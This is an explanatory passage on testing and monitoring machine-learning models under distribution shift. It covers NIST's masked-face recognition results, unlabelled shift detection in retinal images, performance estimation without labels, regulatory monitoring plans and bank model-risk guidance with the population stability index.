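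In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) tested 89 algorithms that companies and a few universities had submitted between April 2019 and March 2020. They ran each one as a black box, without looking inside the software or adjusting it, and the software couldn't learn from the test photographs.

The test checked 5,225,633 webcam pictures of travellers entering the United States against 1,019,232 reference portraits. The portraits came from applications for US immigration benefits and were taken in an office against a white background. Border staff take the webcam pictures quickly, so heads are often tilted and faces are sometimes too dark. Together the two sets contain about 6.2 million photographs of one million people.

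A program located key points on each traveller's face and drew a plain mask over the lower part. The reference portrait stayed unmasked, as it would for a masked traveller with an old passport. NIST used nine mask variants, which differed in three ways:

- **Nose coverage:** low masks sat below the nose, medium ones covered it in the usual way, and high ones reached almost to the eyes.
- **Shape:** wide masks stretched across the whole face, and round ones resembled an N95 respirator.
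- **Colour:** masks were light blue or black.

To measure the effect of one of these, the researchers compared masks that were alike in the other two.

Two error rates describe the results. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs, two photographs of one person, that the software fails to match. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs, photographs of two different people, that it wrongly matches. For genuine scores u, impostor scores v and a threshold T,

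$$\text{FNMR}(T)=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(u_i-T),\qquad \text{FMR}(T)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}H(v_j-T)$$

where N and M are the numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, and H is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. If the software can't produce a template at all, the comparison counts as a low score.

Masks are a covariate shift because they change the photographs but not whether two of them show the same person. NIST tested the same photographs with and without a drawn mask, so the face, light and angle stayed the same and any difference in failures must come from the drawn mask. If an airport had instead compared its failures in June 2020 with those in June 2019, the travellers would have been different people, perhaps of different ages and standing further from the camera, and any of these differences could have changed the failure rate. The size of the mask's effect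 may still depend on the type of photograph, so NIST's figures may not apply to phone selfies.

NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that one impostor pair in 100,000 matched when nobody wore a mask. It kept that threshold for masked photographs because most systems in use have a fixed one. In an invented example, a gate accepts scores of 50 and above. Four travellers score 80, 70, 60 and 55 against their own portraits, and four strangers score 45, 40, 30 and 20. If masks take 20 points off every score, two of the four travellers fail. AUROC would not change, as with the sepsis scores, and a test that reset the threshold for masked photographs would also miss these failures. Lowering the gate's threshold to 35 would let all four travellers through, but it would also admit two strangers who take their masks off.

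### What the masks did to accuracy

Without masks, the most accurate algorithms failed on about 0.3% of genuine pairs. With the high mask, which hides around 70% of the face, the best failed on about 5%. The test used 3,225,633 genuine pairs (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020, *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks*), so these rates amount to about 9,700 and 161,000 failures.

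Those two percentages belong to different algorithms. The table gives the false non-match rates of five algorithms with wide, light blue masks.

| Algorithm | No mask | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ntechlab-008 | 0.3% | 1.8% | 6.4% | 11.3% |
| deepglint-002 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| tevian-005 | 0.6% | 9.6% | 50.4% | not run |
| paravision-004 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| idemia-005 | 1.1% | 20.5% | 64.7% | 69.7% |

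Accuracy on unmasked faces was a poor guide to accuracy on masked ones. Paravision's algorithm ranked 31st without masks and second with them. Tevian's made fewer errors than Paravision's on unmasked faces, but 18 times as many as Paravision's with a medium mask. Ngan and colleagues note that several algorithms that failed on less than 1% of unmasked photographs failed on 20% to 50% of masked ones. A buyer using the unmasked ranking could easily have picked one of these.

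For the median algorithm, failures rose by a factor of about 10 with low masks, 25 with medium ones and 36 with high ones. The last figure is less representative, because NIST tested only 21 algorithms with the wide, light blue high mask, most of them among the more accurate. Wide masks caused roughly twice as many failures as round ones. Most algorithms also did worse with black masks than with light blue ones, and NIST does not know why.

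Similar failure rates could have different causes. With a medium mask, the algorithms 3divi-004 and idemia-005 both failed on about two thirds of genuine pairs. In a sample of 10,000 photographs with that mask, 3divi-004 produced no template for 59.9%, so it mostly failed before it could compare anything. Idemia-005 produced no template for only 0.7%, and it mostly failed because the templates of masked faces were too unlike those from the portraits. An operator would notice the problem with 3divi-004 sooner, because the software returns no usable template.

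False matches mostly fell, usually by less than half. The scoring rule may explain part of the drop, since software that finds no face in a photograph can't match it to a stranger. Even so, a masked stranger was generally no more likely to be wrongly matched than an unmasked one.

A traveller who fails at a gate can normally try again. If failures were random and 5% of attempts failed, allowing a second attempt would reduce the failure rate to 0.25%. Ngan and colleagues warn that a second attempt may not help when the algorithm has a systematic problem with masks. In that case the rate could stay near 5%, and staff would have to check those travellers by hand. NIST included the low mask partly because an operator could ask people to pull the mask below the nose briefly. With deepglint-002, this would cut failures from 2.4% to 0.8%.

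### Drawn masks and real masks

Drawing masks with software let NIST test millions of photographs quickly and give every algorithm exactly the same masks. Ngan and colleagues list several ways in which real masks may differ:

- The software fits each mask to the face, whereas factory-made masks fit some people badly.
- Every drawn mask has a single colour. Patterns, logos or text on a real one could make it harder for software to locate the face.
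- A camera that adjusts its exposure may overexpose the area around the eyes when the mask is dark, or underexpose it when the mask is white.
- Some cameras detect a face before they take the picture, and they may fail to focus on a masked one.

The researchers did not estimate how much these differences would change the error rates. The camera problems would probably add failures that the test can't reveal, because NIST drew the masks onto existing photos. The test measures only the effect of covering part of a face.

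The study also didn't test glasses or eye protection, compare demographic groups, or include people who avoid looking at the camera. It didn't cover one-to-many search, in which software looks for a face in a large database, or the staff who review rejected travellers. In both reports, NIST therefore advises system owners to test their own algorithm on their own images, with real masks.

### The second round

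Four months later, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 algorithms that developers had submitted since mid-March, bringing the total to 152. Developers now knew that NIST would test their software on masked faces, but NIST didn't know which algorithms they had designed to handle masks.

The new algorithms had a median false non-match rate with masks about 25% lower than the older ones. Some developers cut their error rates by as much as a factor of 10. The best algorithms failed on 2.4% to 5% of masked photographs, about the error rate of the best software on unmasked faces in mid-2017. However, deepglint-002 had already reached 2.4% with a medium mask in the first round, so most of the progress came from weaker algorithms catching up. The median new algorithm still failed about 6, 20 and 30 times as often with low, medium and high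 masks as it did without masks. Some algorithms that did well on unmasked faces still failed on 10% to 40% of masked ones.

Some of the improvement may be specific to drawn masks. NIST had published its exact method for drawing them, so developers could have drawn the same masks on their own training photographs. Only a test with real masks could show how much of the improvement carries over to them.

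The second round also tested pairs in which both photographs showed a mask. This happens when an airport photographs a masked passenger at check-in and compares later pictures with that one. Many algorithms failed on fewer genuine pairs than when only one photograph was masked, but at the same threshold, most of them also matched strangers 10 to 100 times as often. A gate set to admit one impostor in 100,000 would then admit between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. An operator who counted only passengers' complaints about failed matches would miss this increase.

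Two algorithms, developed by Idemia and Pensees, kept a nearly constant false match rate across all combinations of masked and unmasked photographs. Idemia's previous algorithm had failed on 64.7% of pairs with a medium mask. Ngan and colleagues describe one way to build software with a stable false match rate. It first checks whether the person is wearing a mask. If neither photograph shows a mask, it compares whole faces. Otherwise, it compares only the area around the eyes.

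### Testing other conditions in 2025 and 2026

In 2023 NIST split the programme in two, one part for software that recognises faces and one for software that analyses images of them. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* still lists the mask test as an ongoing evaluation. The software company Neurotechnology reports in *FRTE Face Masks Effects* that the mask ranking includes 263 algorithms. NIST's (2026) report card for an algorithm from the company KYB-AI has sections on masks, turned heads and the years between two photographs. It also plots both error rates against the threshold for each set of photographs, so a buyer can see what happens when a threshold chosen for one kind of photograph is applied to another.

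NIST now tests most of these conditions with photographs that already contain the difficulty. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* lists separate rankings for photographs taken at least 12 years apart, photographs from self-service kiosks, and photographs of heads turned by 45 degrees or more. The order of the algorithms again depends on the condition. ROC's newest algorithm came fourth on police photographs and 14th on turned heads.

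Real photographs avoid the problems of drawn masks, but they make it harder to find the cause of an error. A kiosk picture may differ from a border picture in camera, lighting and posture, so a higher failure rate for kiosk pictures can't be attributed to any one of these differences. A regulator could use real photographs to estimate how often a product will fail, and altered copies to find out why.

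NIST also tests software that warns of defects in a photograph, such as a partly covered face, before anyone tries to match it. In one test, NIST sets the threshold so that 15 accurate recognition algorithms fail to match 1% of pairs of photographs of the same person. It then removes the 1% of photographs that the warning software rates worst. If the ratings were perfect, no failures would remain, but the software gives some unmatchable photographs good ratings. At a gate, a useful warning lets the traveller remove a mask or face the camera before the recognition software fails.

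### What made the test possible, and who can act on it

NIST already had vendors' face recognition algorithms when the pandemic began. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) records that the agency had published sixteen editions of its verification results in less than three years by March 2020. That month it closed the programme to new submissions because of the virus, but it could still run the algorithms it held, and it published the mask results in July. An agency that first had to recruit vendors, agree on a format and write test software would probably have needed much longer.

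The data came from government operations. Three bodies within the Department of Homeland Security worked with NIST on the study: the Science and Technology Directorate, the Office of Biometric Identity Management, and Customs and Border Protection. Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on its own machines, so the developers don't need access to the photographs. *IREX 10*, NIST's test of iris recognition, uses the term "sequestered" for data held this way. Sequestration protects the people in the photographs and prevents developers from training on the test. Developers could still adjust their software after each result, but NIST limits this by making them wait four months between submissions. The testing programme also needs regular investment. In 2025 NIST suspended its face and iris tests until 8 September to renew its computers and add new datasets, according to Biometric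 Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

Vendors take part voluntarily and pay nothing. They probably do so largely because a good rank is useful advertising. But NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces* points out that a submission doesn't show whether the algorithm is part of any commercial product. A vendor could submit a different version from the one it sells.

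NIST is not a regulator, and a poor result in its tests does not take a product off the market. A border agency or an airport can act on the results by choosing a different algorithm, adding staff or asking travellers to lower their masks. A public buyer can set a maximum failure rate in the contract for people wearing medium masks, measured at the threshold the gate will use. A regulator with authority over the product could require the vendor to submit the version it sells for testing, and to resubmit it after each major update. The regulator would also need the power to act on a bad result.

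These figures should not be applied to police searches, where the photographs are often worse and the software searches a whole database. In *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the Federation of American Scientists describes the arrest of Christopher Gatlin, whom police identified from a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Officers had no corroborating evidence. A regulator of police use would need a separate test on such pictures and a rule on what evidence officers must have besides a match.

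## Detecting a shift in retinal images without knowing the diagnoses

NIST knew exactly how its masked photographs differed from the originals because it had drawn the masks itself. The maker of a medical product rarely knows how new images differ from earlier ones, because its customers take them. It may receive the correct diagnoses months later or never. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) examines how much a manufacturer can learn from the images alone.

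The study used photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Diabetes can damage the retina's blood vessels, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It often leads to blindness, which early screening can prevent. Doctors grade the condition from 0 (healthy) to 4, and grade 2 or above is referable, meaning a specialist should see the patient.

The data were 130,486 images of 31,805 patients, which the company EyePACS had collected from several hospitals in California. The researchers trained a network, as a stand-in for a commercial product, to grade the images. On 26,150 test images, it found 66% of referable cases and correctly cleared 98% of the others. Koch and colleagues say the model would need a better balance between missed cases and false alarms before anyone could use it in a clinic.

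### Why a check of single images misses a subgroup shift

Many monitoring tools look for outliers, which are single images unlike those in the reference data. This works when a broken camera produces black pictures, but it can miss a subgroup shift, in which every new image still looks like many of the old ones.

Suppose a tool flags the strangest 1% of the reference images. A clinic then starts to send only images of "adequate" quality, the lowest of the three usable levels, which make up 40% of the reference data. Even if every flagged reference image had belonged to this group, the tool would flag no more than 2.5% of the clinic's images:

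$$P(\text{flag}\mid g)\le\frac{P(\text{flag})}{\alpha_g}=\frac{0.01}{0.40}=0.025$$

Here α_g is the group's share of the reference data. At least 97.5% of the new images pass, although the better images have disappeared. To notice the change, the manufacturer has to compare the whole set of new images with the whole set of reference images. Koch and colleagues tried three two-sample tests that do this.

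### A classifier trained to tell old images from new

The first test turns the question into a guessing game for a neural network:

1. Collect reference images and new images, and divide each set into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Train a network on the training parts to say whether an image is old or new. It needs no diagnoses, because the only label is the set an image came from.
3. Let the network guess on the held-out images.
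4. If it does better than chance could explain, report a shift.

If both sets come from the same distribution, nothing in an image reveals its set, and the network will be right about half the time. With N held-out images, half old and half new, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{N}}$$

For 500 images, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. By chance alone, the accuracy would be more than 1.645 standard errors above 50% in only 5% of cases, so an accuracy of about 53.7% is significant at the one-sided 5% level. To reach it, the network has to get at least 269 of the 500 images right.

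The test can miss a weak shift, even though the threshold seems low. If the network's true accuracy on such images is 54%, its measured accuracy will pass the threshold in about 55% of tests with 500 images. With 2,000 images, the threshold drops to 51.8%, and the network will pass it in about 97% of tests.

Koch and colleagues used a more sensitive version. Their network gives each image a raw score f, which is higher the more the image looks like one from the reference set, and the test compares the average scores of m old images x and m new images y:

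$$t=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}f(x_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}f(y_j)$$

The statistic t takes into account how confident the network was, which a count of right and wrong guesses ignores. A permutation test determines how large t must be to count as a shift. It shuffles the labels "old" and "new" among the held-out images many times and recomputes t after each shuffle. If fewer than about 5% of the shuffles give a t as large as the one from the real labels, the result counts as a shift.

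All images of one patient should go into the same part. Otherwise the network could recognise patients it has already seen, and the test would report shifts that don't exist. Roschewitz and colleagues give a similar warning about shuffling, and they keep the four images of each mammography exam together to avoid extra false alarms.

### Maximum mean discrepancy with a learned kernel

The second test compares images in pairs. A kernel k is a function that measures how similar two images are. If the two sets come from the same distribution, an old image should on average be as similar to a new image as to another old one. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures departures from this, and Koch and colleagues estimate it as

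$$\widehat{\text{MMD}^2}=S_{\text{old}}+S_{\text{new}}-2\,S_{\text{cross}},\qquad S_{\text{cross}}=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

S_cross is the average similarity between an old image and a new one. S_old and S_new are the average similarities within the old set and within the new set. For example, if the average similarity is 0.62 among old images, 0.60 among new ones and 0.58 across the two sets, the result is 0.62 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.06. The result should be close to zero if both samples come from the same distribution, and a permutation test again sets the threshold.

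Everything depends on the kernel. Comparing retinal images pixel by pixel would mostly pick up differences in position and brightness, so the researchers had a neural network learn what to compare. The network φ turns each image into 128 numbers, and the kernel is

$$k(x,y)=\big[(1-\delta)\,g_a(\varphi(x),\varphi(y))+\delta\big]\,g_b(x,y)$$

where g_a and g_b are bell-shaped functions that fall from 1 towards 0 as their two inputs move apart, and δ sets how much the learned features count. Training adjusts the network to make the MMD between old and new training images as large as possible. The manufacturer then calculates it on held-out images, since a kernel could find chance differences in the images it was trained on.

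The formula compares every image with every other, which takes a lot of memory, so the researchers had to shrink the images from 512 × 512 pixels to 96 × 96 for this test.

### Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the product's outputs

The third test needs no new network. The grading model already gives each image five probabilities, one for each grade, and the manufacturer can compare these between the two sets. For grade c, let F_old,c(s) be the share of old images whose probability is at most s, and F_new,c(s) the same share for new images. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

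$$t_c=\sup_s\,\big|F_{\text{old},c}(s)-F_{\text{new},c}(s)\big|$$

If the model gives grade 2 a probability of at most 0.1 for 70% of old images but only 58% of new ones, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is at least 0.12. With 500 images in each set, a gap of about 0.086 would be significant at the 5% level in a single test.

But there are five tests, one for each grade. If each had a false alarm rate of 5% and they were independent, at least one would raise a false alarm 23% of the time. Koch and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted rate by the number of tests. A test must then be significant at 1% to signal a shift, which requires a gap of about 0.10. The correction keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5% even when the tests are related, but it makes real shifts somewhat harder to detect.

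This test needs no training on new images, so a hospital could start it sooner than the other two. But it can only detect shifts that change the product's outputs.

### How many images each shift required

To simulate shifts, the researchers took the new images from a single group, such as women or patients with another eye disease, while the reference set kept its original mix. They repeated each test many times and counted how often it raised an alarm. The classifier test did best overall. The table gives its detection rates with 1,000 training images from each set. The columns show the number of held-out images from each set.

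| Shift | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other eye diseases present | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Lower image quality | 14% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| A single ethnic group | 39% | 72% | 84% | 93% |
| Women only | 6% | 4% | 8% | 4% |

The rates in the last row are close to the 5% that the test would produce on unchanged data. With 30,000 training images, the classifier test detected the change in patients' sex 79% of the time, while the other two tests did not detect it reliably. Doctors can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal image either. For image quality and other eye diseases, 500 training images and 500 held-out ones were enough to detect every shift. When the new images were so poor that doctors could not have interpreted them, 150 images from each set were enough.

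These numbers determine how soon a clinic can detect a shift. A clinic that photographs 50 patients a day, with two images each, would collect 1,000 images in two weeks and 30,500 in about 14 months.

The choice of network also matters. With 1,000 training images and 500 held-out ones, the researchers' usual network detected every drop in image quality, while a simple four-layer network detected 18% of them. Two manufacturers could therefore both truthfully report running a classifier test every month, even if one of the tests were nearly useless.

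### Detection compared with performance

The next table compares the ease of detection with the grading model's performance on the same groups. Sensitivity and specificity refer to referable disease.

| Source of the new images | Training images needed by the classifier test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Adequate quality only | 500 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
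| Other eye diseases present | 500 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| White patients | 100 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Asian patients | 500 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Patients of African descent | 500 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Latin American patients | 2,000 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Women | 30,000 (79% detected) | 0.66 | 0.98 |

The test always detects a drop in image quality, yet the model would still find the same share of referable cases. Its accuracy in naming the exact grade would fall slightly, from 0.87 to 0.84. If all patients had another eye disease, the model would miss fewer cases of retinopathy but wrongly refer about twice as many healthy patients. Whether this counts as harm depends on which error matters more to the clinic. The change in patients' sex is hard to detect, but the model's sensitivity is 0.66 for both sexes, so missing the change would do little harm here.

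Sensitivity varies much more with ethnicity, from 0.50 for Native American patients to 0.79 for Indian patients. The lowest figure is uncertain because only 261 test images came from Native American patients. The study's other figures imply that about 45 of those images showed referable disease, in which case the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65. The difference between white and Indian patients is based on several times as many cases and is unlikely to be due to chance, though part of it could come from differences in how advanced the disease was.

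The tests easily found most of these ethnic shifts, but the simulated shifts were extreme. In practice, a clinic's mix of patients usually changes gradually. Koch and colleagues varied the strength of the quality shift and found that weaker shifts were harder to detect, especially for the second and third tests.

A small shift can also do serious harm to a few people. Suppose 5% of a clinic's patients now belong to a group in which the product misses every case. Even a network that recognised every image from this group could not tell the other 95% of new images from old ones, so its accuracy would be at most 52.5%. With 500 held-out images, this is below the threshold, so a test based on accuracy would usually miss the shift. If the group's images look unusual, an outlier detector may catch them, so it makes sense to run both tests.

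### The same question in other image data

The third test comes from *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), which compared ways of detecting shift in handwritten digits and small photographs of everyday objects. To create shifts, the researchers added noise, rotated images or removed part of one class. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on a classifier's outputs did best overall, detecting 47% of the shifts with 100 images. A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones detected 21%, though it improved with more images.

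The retinal study found the opposite ranking. Koch and colleagues suspect that the classifier test benefits from the field's long experience in training ordinary classifiers. The kinds of shift probably matter too. Blurring or rotating a digit tends to change a classifier's output, while a patient's sex barely affects the grading of retinopathy. The results of Roschewitz and colleagues on mammograms and chest X-rays, described earlier, fit this explanation.

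*Failing Loudly* also describes two clear cases of harmless shift. In one, the old photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones from the other. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy didn't fall. In the other, the tests detected a shift between the standard training and test images of the digit collection MNIST, which researchers had assumed were divided at random. The sixes in the training images leaned slightly to the right. The probability of such a difference arising by chance was below one in a billion, but the lean had no practical effect on the classifier.

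Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether a shift is harmful. The network that separates old images from new ones also identifies those most likely to be new. An expert labels these images, and the manufacturer checks how often the product gets them right. In their experiments, this gave a good approximation of the true accuracy with a hundredth to a thousandth of the labels. Accuracy on these images may be lower than accuracy on all new images, because they are the most unusual.

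*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore et al., 2024) applied such tests to 239,235 hospital chest X-rays, taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners in Ontario. The tests repeatedly compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one. A test that combined image features with the model's outputs detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, with some delay. The model's average AUROC over 14 findings barely changed.

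The researchers then artificially changed the mix of patients in sets of 4,000 images. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 triggered the alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30% more. The researchers could not explain the difference. When they added more men, even a 50% increase was not significant with 500 images, but the test detected a 40% increase with 4,000. A small hospital could need months to collect that many X-rays.

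Kore and colleagues point out that detecting shifts without diagnoses is useful even to a hospital that regularly checks them. Suppose a product is 90% accurate for men and 80% for women, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once its patient mix. The check will give an accuracy of 89%, even if the mix has since reversed and the true accuracy is 81%. If a test detects the shift, the hospital knows to draw a new sample.

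After a test detects a shift, someone has to find the cause. Roschewitz and colleagues automated part of this work and tried their method on retinal images from India, France and the United States, among other data. Their program estimates from the product's outputs how common the disease is among the new patients. It then resamples the reference images to match that rate and compares the image features again. If the difference disappears, the program attributes the shift to disease frequency. If it remains, the images themselves have changed, and a further test on the outputs shows whether disease frequency has changed too.

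### Estimating performance without diagnoses

Some recent methods try to estimate performance directly from unlabelled data. The simplest uses the model's own confidence. A model that gives its chosen answer a probability of 90% should be right in nine out of ten such cases. If that holds, the average confidence over M new images estimates the accuracy:

$$\widehat{\text{accuracy}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max_j\,p_{ij}$$

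where p_ij is the probability the model gives to answer j for image i. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so developers first calibrate these probabilities on labelled data. A common method divides the model's raw scores z by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{z_{ij}/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_{ik}/T}}$$

With two possible answers and raw scores of 2 and 0, the model's confidence is 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. The developer chooses the T at which average confidence matches the measured accuracy on the old data, then uses the same T on the new data.

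A single T for all classes can mislead when one class is much more common, as "healthy" is in screening. Models are often too confident about common classes and not confident enough about rare ones. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore calibrate each class separately and combine several measures of confidence. This also lets them estimate sensitivity, which matters more than accuracy in screening. Suppose 10 patients with an alert each have an 80% probability of disease, and 90 patients without one each have a 5% probability. The expected numbers of true cases are 8 and 4.5, so the estimated sensitivity is 8/12.5, or 64%.

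Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, Li and colleagues report estimation errors 43% smaller than those of earlier methods in real-world classification. They concentrated on changes in how images are taken. A regulator cannot tell from a relative improvement how far off the estimate may be for a particular product. The calibration also comes from old data, so a model could be confident but wrong on images from a new camera.

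Another method reuses the labelled reference images but gives more weight to those that resemble the new ones:

$$\widehat{\text{accuracy}}_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{old}}(x_i)}\,c_i$$

Here c_i is 1 if the product was right about reference image i and 0 if it was wrong. This calculation extends the earlier one, which used two groups of users, to cases where nobody has defined the groups. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume P(y | x), the right answer for a given input, has stayed the same.

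A manufacturer can also simulate shifts before they happen. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) simulated changes of scanner and patient group in chest X-rays, and compared the resulting changes in performance with those on real images. The correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best of the older methods. Agreement on how the changes ranked from mildest to worst was much lower, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a few large drops may account for much of the high correlation. Changes of patient group had smaller and more variable effects than changes of scanner, and their effects were harder to predict.

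Whether a monitor predicts harm depends on the measure of harm. Badea and colleagues tried to predict how much each of their 30 alterations of chest X-rays would worsen a classifier's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The average movement in the model's output probabilities predicted this with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for guessing the average damage from other kinds of alteration. But for losses in AUROC and F1 score, the same signal did worse than the guess, and a comparison of image features did best. A manufacturer that advertises a detector of harmful shifts should therefore say which performance measure it predicts.

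*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes training a second model to predict the product's errors and monitoring the share of cases with a large predicted error. Under its assumptions, the paper proves an upper limit on the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm. The proof doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect real harm. In a simplified version that Badea and colleagues built, the second model explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in two classifiers' errors. They consider this too weak to test the method fairly, but it shows that errors can be hard to predict from a product's outputs.

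### The shift that no unlabelled test can detect

All the methods so far compute a quantity from the new images or from the product's outputs on them. A pure concept shift doesn't change the distribution of these quantities, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate will raise an alarm 5% of the time, no matter how many images it uses.

Suppose a new guideline says that patients with grade 1 retinopathy should also see a specialist. The retinal test set contains 3,707 images of grade 2 or above and 1,882 of grade 1. The model found about 2,450 of the first group and wrongly flagged roughly 450 other images. Even if all of those were grade 1, it would find only about 2,900 of 5,589 cases under the new guideline. Its sensitivity would fall from 0.66 to about 0.5 at best, although the images, the model and its outputs would be unchanged.

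The methods that estimate performance also cannot detect concept shift. A model's confidence does not change when doctors adopt a new guideline, and reweighted reference images keep their old diagnoses. Dolin and colleagues therefore test for concept shift by comparing inputs paired with their diagnoses across two periods, which requires diagnoses from both.

Labelled tests are expensive. To measure a sensitivity of 66% to within five percentage points, a manufacturer needs about 345 referable cases. Only 14% of the retinal images show one, so doctors would have to grade about 2,400 images. Unlabelled tests can reduce how often doctors need to do this, but a regulator that relied on them alone would have no protection against concept shift.

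### What a regulator could specify

A requirement to "monitor for drift" would leave all the important choices to the manufacturer. A regulator could instead require the monitoring plan to state five things.

The first is the reference data, which should be the fixed set of images on which the manufacturer measured its claimed performance. Kore and colleagues compared recent periods with each other, which works for a sudden event such as the pandemic. If patients change slowly, though, each month may look much like the one before, even as conditions become very different from those of the product's original test.

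The plan should also name the test and the network it uses, since a weak network can make a good method useless. For images, the evidence favours running a classifier test together with a test on the product's outputs. The manufacturer would then have to divide the permitted false alarm rate between the two tests.

A test's sample size should be stated together with the smallest shift it must detect, and that shift should be chosen according to the harm it would cause. Suppose a product finds 67% of cases in most patients but 54% in one group, and the regulator will not accept an overall sensitivity below 63%. Sensitivity falls to that limit when the group makes up about 30% of patients with the disease. The manufacturer should show that its test detects a shift of this size reliably, for example at least 80% of the time, and report how many weeks a typical clinic would need to supply enough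 images.

The manufacturer can show this before the product goes on sale. It draws a new set of images from the reference set, deliberately including too many patients from the group in question, then runs the test and repeats the process many times. Roschewitz and colleagues used 200 repetitions, which would measure a detection rate of 80% to within about six percentage points. Running the same simulation without changing the mix of patients verifies the fifth item, the false alarm rate. Koch and colleagues used a rate of 5%, but a manufacturer that tests every week needs to correct for repeated testing.

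They also recommend trying the tests on past shifts in a real product before relying on them. In the EU, the manufacturer would run the tests, because it has the data and knows the product. An outside auditor would find this harder, but could check the simulation results and reproduce some of them.

An alarm should lead to an investigation, because many shifts are harmless. The plan should say who looks for the cause, how many new images doctors will grade, and what drop in sensitivity would make the manufacturer restrict or withdraw the product. Doctors should also grade a random sample at fixed intervals, even without an alarm, and whenever a guideline changes the right answer.

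## Watching a model in use, from credit scoring to hospital alarms

Banks have monitored statistical models in use for decades, under written guidance from their supervisors. A credit scoring model uses what a bank knows about applicants, such as income and past debts, to rank them by how likely they are to repay. The mix of applicants changes with the economy, the bank's advertising and the loans it offers, so a model built on one decade's borrowers can be less accurate for the next decade's. Hospitals now have the same problem with their warning models, and much of the same mathematics applies.

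### US guidance for banks in 2011 and 2026

In April 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The guidance is usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The OCC (2011) said that a bank should validate a model by evaluating whether its design makes sense, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened. In its covering letter, the Federal Reserve (2011) told all banking organisations to make sure that their internal policies were consistent with the guidance.

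On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve again issued it jointly with the OCC, and this time also with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance keeps the three parts of validation, and monitoring still means checking whether a model performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. If results stay outside the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The agencies let each bank choose the statistic, limits and schedule.

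The agencies say that the new text contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance applies to AI models in general, so it covers credit scores produced by machine learning. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because the agencies consider both too new and changeable. Banks have to rely on their general risk management for these. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced a plan to ask banks and others for information about the use of AI, including both excluded kinds. It also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring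 models.

### The population stability index

Many banks check for changes among their applicants with the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides the scores into bands. For each band i, it compares the actual share of applicants today, a, with the expected share, e, from the data on which it built the model:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Suppose the bank uses three bands:

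| Band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | Logarithm of the ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 30% | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |

The index is 0.24. By custom, banks treat a value below 0.1 as stable, one between 0.1 and 0.25 as worth checking, and one above 0.25 as a major change. This bank would therefore get no alarm, even though its share of high-risk applicants has doubled.

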